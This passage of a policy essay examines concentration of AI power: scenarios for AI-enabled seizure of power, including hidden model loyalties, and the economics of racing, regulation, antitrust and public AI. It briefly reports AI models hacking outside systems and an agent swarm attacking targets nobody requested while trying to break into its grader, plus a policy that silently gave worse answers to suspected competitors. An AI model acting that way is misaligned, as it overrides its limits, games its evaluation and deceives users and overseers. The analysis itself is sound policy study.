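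MacAskill and Moorhouse offer part of the missing explanation. Human supporters age, change their minds and die, which has helped to end many regimes. A ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the state's AI workers with fresh copies. This explains how a regime might last for a very long time, but not how likely it is to come to power. It also depends on the model remaining loyal when circumstances change greatly.

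### Observations that would change the odds

Events over the next few years could make each scenario more or less plausible.

| Scenario | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler stops needing people's cooperation | Armies and police forces use systems that can apply force without human approval, and one office can change their instructions | Several institutions must approve such changes, and the systems refuse unlawful orders in outside tests |
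| A small group has exclusive access | Companies' internal models pull further ahead of public ones | Rivals catch up within months, and auditors can see how companies use their best models |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | A few employees can alter a model without review | Independent teams test each model and its training records |
| One country outgrows the rest | Its growth keeps accelerating while other countries' growth does not | Other countries copy its technology and grow as quickly |
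| People gradually lose influence | Wages and taxes on work shrink as shares of the economy, and AI spends more money without approval | People keep independent incomes and regularly overrule AI decisions |

AI companies hold much of the evidence about exclusive access. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much research AI does, how companies supervise it and what goes wrong. They find that current reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must measure.

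Gradual disempowerment should leave more public traces. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. Such a fall would not prove that gradual disempowerment was happening, because weaker trade unions or more powerful employers could also cause it.

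Rising use of AI also does not show whether people could do without a particular system, since they can rely on it heavily and still be able to replace it. A government could test its own dependence by returning an automated service to human staff for a week and recording which tasks the staff could no longer do.

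## Whether fewer AI developers would be safer

Seizing power with AI is easier when few people control the best systems, which is a reason to want many developers. But having fewer developers may reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, because competition can make developers careless, thieves have more targets when more companies hold a dangerous model, and a government can watch three companies more closely than thirty.

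Suppose that each company with a model that could help someone design a biological weapon has a 2 per cent chance per year of having it stolen. If the risks are independent, two such companies have a 4 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year, and 20 companies have a 33 per cent chance. One theft is enough for the model to spread, because whoever has the weights can copy them.

Supervision needs inspectors who understand frontier models, and few people do. Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If there were only three companies to supervise, a slow agency might just be able to keep up.

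### A model of the race

The argument about rivalry has a mathematical version, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built to study a race for the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

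$$c - s$$

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 – s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 – e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, where neither knows how capable either team is, each has a 50 per cent chance of success if both are completely safe. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning the race rises to 59.5 per cent. It might now cause a disaster, but its chance of success is still higher than before, at 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6 per cent, so both teams have a reason to cut safety.

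The two teams stop cutting safety when both reach a level of 0.5. Each then has a 25 per cent chance of success, and a team that cut further to 0.4 would lower its own chance to 23.8 per cent. The race ends in disaster half the time, though both teams would have been better off staying completely safe.

When nobody knows any team's capability, n teams settle at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams in the same situation would settle at 0.2, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution.

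The number of teams and their enmity have the same effect on safety in this formula. Two teams are as safe as one if they mind a rival's success half as much, and five are as safe as one if they mind it a fifth as much. The model therefore supports shared ownership or agreements between companies as much as it supports having fewer companies.

In the race between the two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability or both teams'. AI companies know roughly where they stand because public tests rank their models. The tests that help a government supervise these companies may therefore also make the race more dangerous.

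More teams usually mean more risk in the model, but the result reverses if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, which is what a high μ means. With e still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |

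The reversal comes at a μ of about 7. In this version, a team cuts safety only if its capability is below a limit, which is 2 with two teams and 5 with five. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the limit. At a μ of 10, every team is below the limit 4 per cent of the time with two teams and about 3 per cent with five. In those cases, the winner's average chance of causing a disaster is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

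The model assumes that any team that wants complete safety can have it, so a lone team is always safe. A real developer could want to be safe and still overlook a flaw. The model also assumes a single finish line. If the best AI systems keep overtaking one another, a company loses less by finishing a month late and has less reason to skip a test.

Evidence from real companies is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one incident in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Competition may explain why the executives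 ignored the warnings, but a complacent monopolist might have ignored them too.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a dangerous capability by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws, so the restriction gave defenders a head start.

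The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned in a statement that the model could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). It did not want to rely on a company's restraint. When news came that the White House might oversee tests of powerful models before release, the institute called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

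Others doubted how large the danger was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos showed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The head start was short. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By October an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. One company's restraint can give defenders some months to prepare, but the capability will not stay scarce once other developers catch up.

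Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to private companies deciding who gets access at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) criticises a different Anthropic policy from that summer, which let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. He writes that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

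The limits on Mythos Preview kept a hacking tool from criminals, while the silent downgrade would have kept Anthropic's answers from its competitors. But Anthropic made both decisions, and outsiders often can't tell whether a restriction protects the public or the business.

### One project instead of several

Some proposals go further and would merge all Western efforts to build AGI into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues give their best guess that merging them would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

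A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between companies that stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate.

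The effect on competition with China is uncertain. If the United States combined all its computing power in one project, it might gain a larger lead, which would let it slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

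A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more tempting target, so the chance of theft might not stay at the 2 per cent in the earlier example. Hadshar and colleagues think that theft would become harder but that China would try harder to steal the technology, and they cannot say which effect would be larger.

Forethought worries most about the power a single AI project would hold. Rival developers have a reason to expose wrongdoing at an AI company, and they employ many of the people skilled enough to recognise it. Competition also pushes a company to sell its best systems, whereas a lone project could keep them for itself and the government it works with. The project's charter could require it to sell access, accept audits and stay out of politics, but Forethought points out that competition would no longer enforce these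 promises, and a very powerful project might drop them. Korinek and Vipra likewise regard competition policy as a possible check on whoever controls AGI.

An international project might keep more of these checks, because the member governments would watch one another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours the idea. One option Forethought discusses is named after Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. The members would still share the same systems and so the same flaws.

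### How far a mistake spreads

If there is only one developer, its mistakes affect everyone who uses AI. Whether that is worse than several developers making separate mistakes depends on the kind of harm. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent developers misses one.

Ten developers are safer than one if a flaw in an AI system biases it against some loan applicants, because people whom one system misjudges can go elsewhere. But if the flaw could cause a pandemic, ten developers are about nine times as dangerous as one, because a single failure by any of them is enough. Some people who disagree about the right number of developers may be thinking of different disasters.

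The chance of missing a flaw also depends on how many people look for it. Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safe because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He says university researchers are now largely unable to use state-of-the-art systems that grew out of their work.

Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, and flying is still very safe, partly because independent investigators examine crashes and publish what they find. AI might likewise be safe with few developers if many outsiders could inspect their work. But a developer that controls access to its systems can shut out its critics, and if it is the only developer, they cannot turn to another.

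### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Laws could reduce the number of developers even if no companies planned to merge. A mandatory audit that costs $20 million a year would take 20 per cent of revenue from a start-up with $100 million in sales, but 0.05 per cent from a company with $40 billion. Critics who think this is the real purpose of AI safety rules call them regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself.

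Some safety measures are more likely than others to drive out smaller AI developers. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord's weakness is that the companies police themselves. But it places no burden on smaller developers, so it is hard to see how it would drive them out.

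Amodei called the accord only "a start". In November he proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train. Amodei opposes a general pause. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

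David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October, he had made a more specific objection to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

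The objection to a fixed compute threshold has some merit, because start-ups could soon cross it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year. A start-up whose training runs now use a hundredth of the threshold would cross it in about three years if they grew that fast. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when a start-up trains it, unless defences have improved in the meantime. Thresholds based on capability, which Amodei prefers for pacing, would at least track the danger more closely.

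*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. One answer comes from the racing model, in which a team that becomes more careful alone lowers its own chance of success, while a rule for everyone can leave all the teams better off. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. Companies can still take some steps alone. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

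Some people who want strict regulation also distrust Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every measure in the September version benefits Anthropic, such as making its own testing practices compulsory for everyone else. He also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent, because he expects them to apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November plan would give evaluators legal backing, which answers part of this criticism, but the pay gap would remain.

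For developers outside the largest companies, access to computing power may be a bigger problem than safety rules. Konwinski reports that researchers from universities and companies met in July and resolved to build a shared research centre with its own frontier-scale computing power. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, so a $20 million audit would not be the deciding barrier. Rules that demand lasting safeguards could be a greater obstacle than audits for developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

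### Facts and values

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could check whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival releases a better model. Embedded evaluators could publish how many serious faults they found that the company's own staff had missed. Researchers could also survey start-ups after a law took effect to find out what it cost them and how many gave up training their own models.

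Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose that merging all Western developers would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 6 per cent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the merger, while someone who thinks the catastrophe is twice as bad should support it.

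People also differ on how much risk is worth taking to get the benefits of AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei counts such deaths among the harms of going too slowly. A person who gives more weight to future generations might accept a longer delay.

Konwinski's objection is partly about who has the right to decide. He would still object if a company made every safety decision correctly, because the people affected by those decisions did not choose the company to make them.

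## What competition rules and public alternatives have achieved

Governments can act against concentration without agreeing on an ideal number of AI developers. They can block mergers, open phones and messaging apps to rival assistants, control prices, build their own computers or take shares in AI companies. For AI, most of these remedies are proposals or have yet to take effect. The clearest result so far is on WhatsApp, where a French start-up can keep its assistant running only in places where regulators have ordered Meta to allow it.

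### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger control lets an authority examine a purchase before it closes and try to stop or change it. It addresses vertical integration and companies that get rid of rivals by buying them.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The site holds more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia would pay shareholders $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion to keep staff. Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open and keep working with several cloud companies.

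As with other vertical deals, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would barely change, so American officials would have to show how Nvidia could use the site against its rivals. For example, Nvidia might make sure that new models run first and best on its own chips, leaving customers with other companies' chips fewer models ready to use.

The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). By late October the department had not issued a second request, the formal demand for information that opens an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

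These questions accompany a longer investigation of Nvidia. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion and hired its top executives instead of buying the company, and the department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI was structured similarly.

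European authorities may be unable to review Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only $150 million a year, according to *AI Antitrust*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA (Bologa, 2026). Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount, so revenue is a poor guide to how much the site matters.

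The Commission has reviewed a deal below the EU's normal threshold once before. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips work more efficiently. The deal was also below Italy's normal threshold, but Italian law lets the national authority "call in" smaller deals that may harm competition. Italy did so and referred the case to the Commission, which approved the purchase without conditions, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* recounts.

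Nvidia sued anyway. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had ruled that the Commission may not accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal under its own law. The ruling left open whether a call-in power is enough. Nvidia argues that it is not, and in its court filing calls Italy's power "loosely defined", according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*.

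The EU's General Court is due to rule in Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia loses, a country with call-in powers could refer the Hugging Face deal in the same way. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may lose its main way to review small but important AI deals, and companies could face separate national reviews instead. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them, according to the legal news service MLex.

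Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. According to Bologa, the organisations fear that Europe would replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

Merger control has helped keep the chip designer Arm independent, but blocking a merger doesn't prevent a company from gaining power of its own. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm in 2022, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Arm now competes in data-centre chips while supplying designs that other chip makers need, and Bologa notes that the same commission is reportedly investigating whether Arm is abusing that position.

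### Opening WhatsApp and Android to rival assistants

Interoperability rules require the owner of a platform to let other companies' products work with it. They are meant to limit the owner's control over the channels through which AI reaches users.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to ban general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, but kept its own assistant in the app. A Spanish company, the French start-up Agentik and the developer of the Poke.com assistant complained to the European Commission, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

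Meta then offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and the Commission could fine Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* that this was the EU's first emergency order of its kind since 2019.

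Meta said it would appeal. It had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that chatbots strained its systems, but the Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also complains that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free a service that European businesses pay for. This objection has some force because ChatGPT is already the most popular assistant, and the order could add to OpenAI's lead by weakening Meta's control of WhatsApp.

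The first sign of the order's effect came in December, when Meta told Twin, a Paris start-up with an assistant on WhatsApp, to stop sending ordinary replies to users by 4 January 2027. *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice exempts the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil, the three places where authorities have ordered Meta to admit rivals. Twin's product and Meta's terms are the same everywhere, so the orders are the obvious reason for the exemptions.

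This evidence comes from one company's published email and is about access, not how many people use Twin. After the deadline, researchers could compare use of rival assistants in Brazil, say, with use in similar countries that have no order. If use were about the same, WhatsApp would matter less to competition than the Commission thinks.

Android has a larger set of rules, but they have not taken effect. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to let other companies' services work properly with its phone software. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified that Google must give rival AI assistants access to 11 Android functions on terms comparable to Gemini's, according to BTW Media. Users will be able to call up another assistant by voice and have it book a taxi through an app. About 60 per cent of EU users have an Android device, and they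 should see the changes from July 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone bypasses its safety protections. An assistant that can read messages and act in other apps could do a lot of damage if criminals took control of it. But Gemini already has this access, so the dispute is about whether Google can check other companies' assistants well enough. The Commission says its measures include safeguards for privacy and security.

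A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, including with chatbots that search the web. Google has had to offer such data since March 2024, but the Commission concedes that this has been ineffective so far. Even a good offer may do little for established rivals, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that sharing Google's data with Bing would leave Google's market share unchanged.

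Data portability, the right of users to take their data elsewhere, targets their reluctance to switch services. EU law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have given a company. An AI assistant's memory may also contain conclusions it has drawn about a person, which a rival would have to be able to interpret. Portability could therefore matter much more for assistants than for search engines, which people can already switch with almost no effort.

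### Rules against favouring one's own AI

Equal access on a phone is one case of a broader rule that a company may not use one layer of the AI stack to favour its own products in another. Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about cloud companies, and Bologa quotes her example of a dominant provider that gives its own AI lower prices or priority access to computing power.

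A rule requiring equal prices would not be enough to stop a cloud company from favoring its own AI division. Suppose the company charges that division $2 an hour for a chip and charges rival developers $4. If a regulator demands one price, the company can charge everybody $4. The company as a whole loses nothing, because its cloud division earns the extra $2 that its AI division pays, and rivals still pay $4. When chips are scarce, the company could also charge everybody the same price but serve its own division first. A regulator would have to check waiting times and technical support as well as prices.

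Nvidia has about 85 per cent of the AI chip market, and some of its strongest potential competitors are the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design themselves. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, argues that these chips strengthen the three companies' hold on cloud services and will do little to reduce Nvidia's power.

Model developers can also favour particular customers, as OpenAI did when it gave a few companies early access to GPT-4. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls the infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build future applications.

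Enforcement has gone furthest against Google. An American court has limited how it can promote Gemini. Google also faces a pending EU case about whether it favours its own services in search results, which touches on Gemini's role in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Regulating AI like a utility

Some legal scholars think AI will become a natural monopoly and want it regulated like electricity or water. A utility usually has to serve everyone who pays, on equal terms, at prices a regulator approves. This kind of regulation preserves economies of scale and is meant to pass the savings on to customers.

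A traditional regulator works out how much revenue a utility may collect in a year:

$$R = O + D + rB$$

O is the cost of running the service, D is the value its equipment loses during the year, B is the capital invested, and r is the return investors may earn. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on running costs and has $100 billion of data centres that lose $20 billion in value each year. With an allowed return of 8 per cent, it could collect $38 billion.

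The regulator has to get r, the allowed rate of return, about right. If it allows 8 per cent when investors would have accepted 6, every extra $10 billion of data centres earns them $200 million a year more than they needed, even if nobody needs the data centres. AI prices also change unusually fast. By the OECD's index, the price of a given quality of model has been roughly halving each year. At that pace, a cap set at the market price would be twice the market price a year later. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a cap on one type of fee can also push up another.

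Critics reply that AI is not a natural monopoly. They point to open-weight models that quickly follow the leading ones. They also point to newer training methods that improve models by having them practise tasks in purpose-built environments, so companies don't have to rely only on making models bigger.

A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety. It might have forced Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview to any paying customer while defenders were still using it to repair their software. A workable rule would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, and someone outside the company would have to decide when that exception applied.

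For AI models, all of this remains a proposal. The WhatsApp order comes closest, since it requires Meta to serve its rivals for free. But it covers a messaging service whose costs Meta has already paid, and setting a price for that is much easier than setting one for a new frontier model every few months.

### Public computers and public models

Governments can also lower the cost of entry by building computers for researchers or paying for models that anyone may use. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia processors.

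That is within the range that developers use to train leading models, though the laboratories have other scientific work to do. Solstice gives researchers an alternative to renting from private companies, but the department designed it with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, so it also adds to Nvidia's sales.

Supporters of public AI disagree about how much help from industry is acceptable. In notes on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper *The national security case for public AI*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood objects to the idea that involving private partners defeats the purpose of public AI. He argues that the public sector cannot replicate what the whole AI industry has built, and that the industry grew out of partnerships with governments and universities.

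A public model could help people who never use it. In the invented example based on Athey and Scott Morton's economic model, an AI supplier with no access fee could charge firms $7 per unit, because a unit cost $8 to make without AI and $1 in labour with it. If a free public model let firms make a unit for $5, they would refuse to pay the supplier more than $4. The public model could be worse than the private one as long as it was much better than no AI, but the government would have to keep paying for it even if few firms used it.

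### Government shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to give half of their equity, as a one-time tax, to a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to Avi-Yonah (2026) in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a contribution of 5 per cent from each leading company. The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* describes the administration as moving to take 5 per cent of OpenAI.

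If Sanders' fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, every American would get roughly $800. A 5 per cent stake in the same companies would pay about $80. Public ownership changes who receives the profits, which determined much of the harm in Athey and Scott Morton's model, but it doesn't make the market less concentrated. A country that imports American AI would also gain nothing from a fund for Americans.

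*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and says critics overlook their civic benefits. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". The institute usually wants more government action against large technology companies, so opposition to these stakes does not come only from people who want less of it.

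One reason for doubt is that a government that owns shares has an incentive to protect their value. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that such a government might weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into uses where it does not belong. If Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's stake in it would too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips. The same government would decide whether Nvidia may buy Hugging Face.

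The free-market Cato Institute (2026) argues that even a "voluntary" government stake in a company would not be an ordinary deal, because the government can affect the company's contracts, energy supply and antitrust cases. The company might give up shares in the hope of better treatment.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), also on Schneier's website, proposes full public ownership if investors lose faith in the two companies. The government would then own working models and would not have to regulate a private owner. It would also hold the kind of combined power that Forethought feared from a single national project.

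### How the remedies depend on where AI goes

Gahntz's four scenarios differ partly on whether models become interchangeable. The remedies would not work equally well in each.

| Remedy | If models become interchangeable | If one developer pulls far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Still useful for chips, cloud services and distribution | Can stop the leader from buying others, but not from improving its own model |
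| Access to phones and apps | Very useful, because placement may decide which model people use | Of little use to weaker rivals, and may bring the leader more users |
| Bans on favouring one's own AI | Useful where the owner of a cloud or phone system also sells models | Useful to companies that build on the leader's model and compete with its products |
| Utility regulation | Unnecessary for models, perhaps useful for chips or cloud services | The best fit, if the regulator can estimate costs |
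| Public computers and models | A public model could match private ones and hold prices down | A fallback for ordinary tasks, but not for the hardest ones |
| Government shares | Little profit for the public to share | Large profits, and a strong temptation to protect the leader |

Governments have gone furthest with merger control and access rules, which suit the first of these futures better. That is reasonable while several companies' best models remain close in capability. But if AI systems began to speed up AI research, a developer might keep its strongest system for internal use, and rules about phones and messaging apps would not apply to it. A duty to sell access would still apply, and a rival with enough public computing power could catch up.

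### Acting too early or too late

Opponents of intervention fear that it will slow innovation. A company may invest less in a platform it has to share with competitors. The R Street Institute's *The siren song of the golden share* goes further and treats any form of government control over AI as a fundamental threat to American innovation. Rules can cause delays. In 2024, Apple held back its new AI features from European users, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. A delay like this disadvantages users, though the company chooses it and may hope to pressure regulators.

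People who favour early action reply that governments left the internet platforms alone until they were monopolies. The European Commission fined Google over its Android practices in 2018, and the EU's highest court confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion only in July 2026. The United States sued Google over search in 2020, when the company already dominated the market, and the appeals continue. By contrast, the Commission's WhatsApp order came eight months after Meta changed its terms.

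The internet precedent does not prove that early action would have worked, because nobody knows how search would have developed under different rules. It is also relevant only if AI markets come to be dominated by one company in the same way, and the American court that ruled on remedies against Google found AI highly competitive. A regulator who acts early may guess wrong about which company or layer will matter.

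Some wrong guesses are easier to correct than others. If Meta wins its case, it will have lost some fees but can start charging rivals again. If the Commission had waited and small assistants had gone out of business, a later victory would not have brought them back. A completed merger is also hard to reverse, since the two companies soon share staff, software and customers. Delay is therefore a bigger problem for the authorities in the Hugging Face case, where they can still act before the companies combine.
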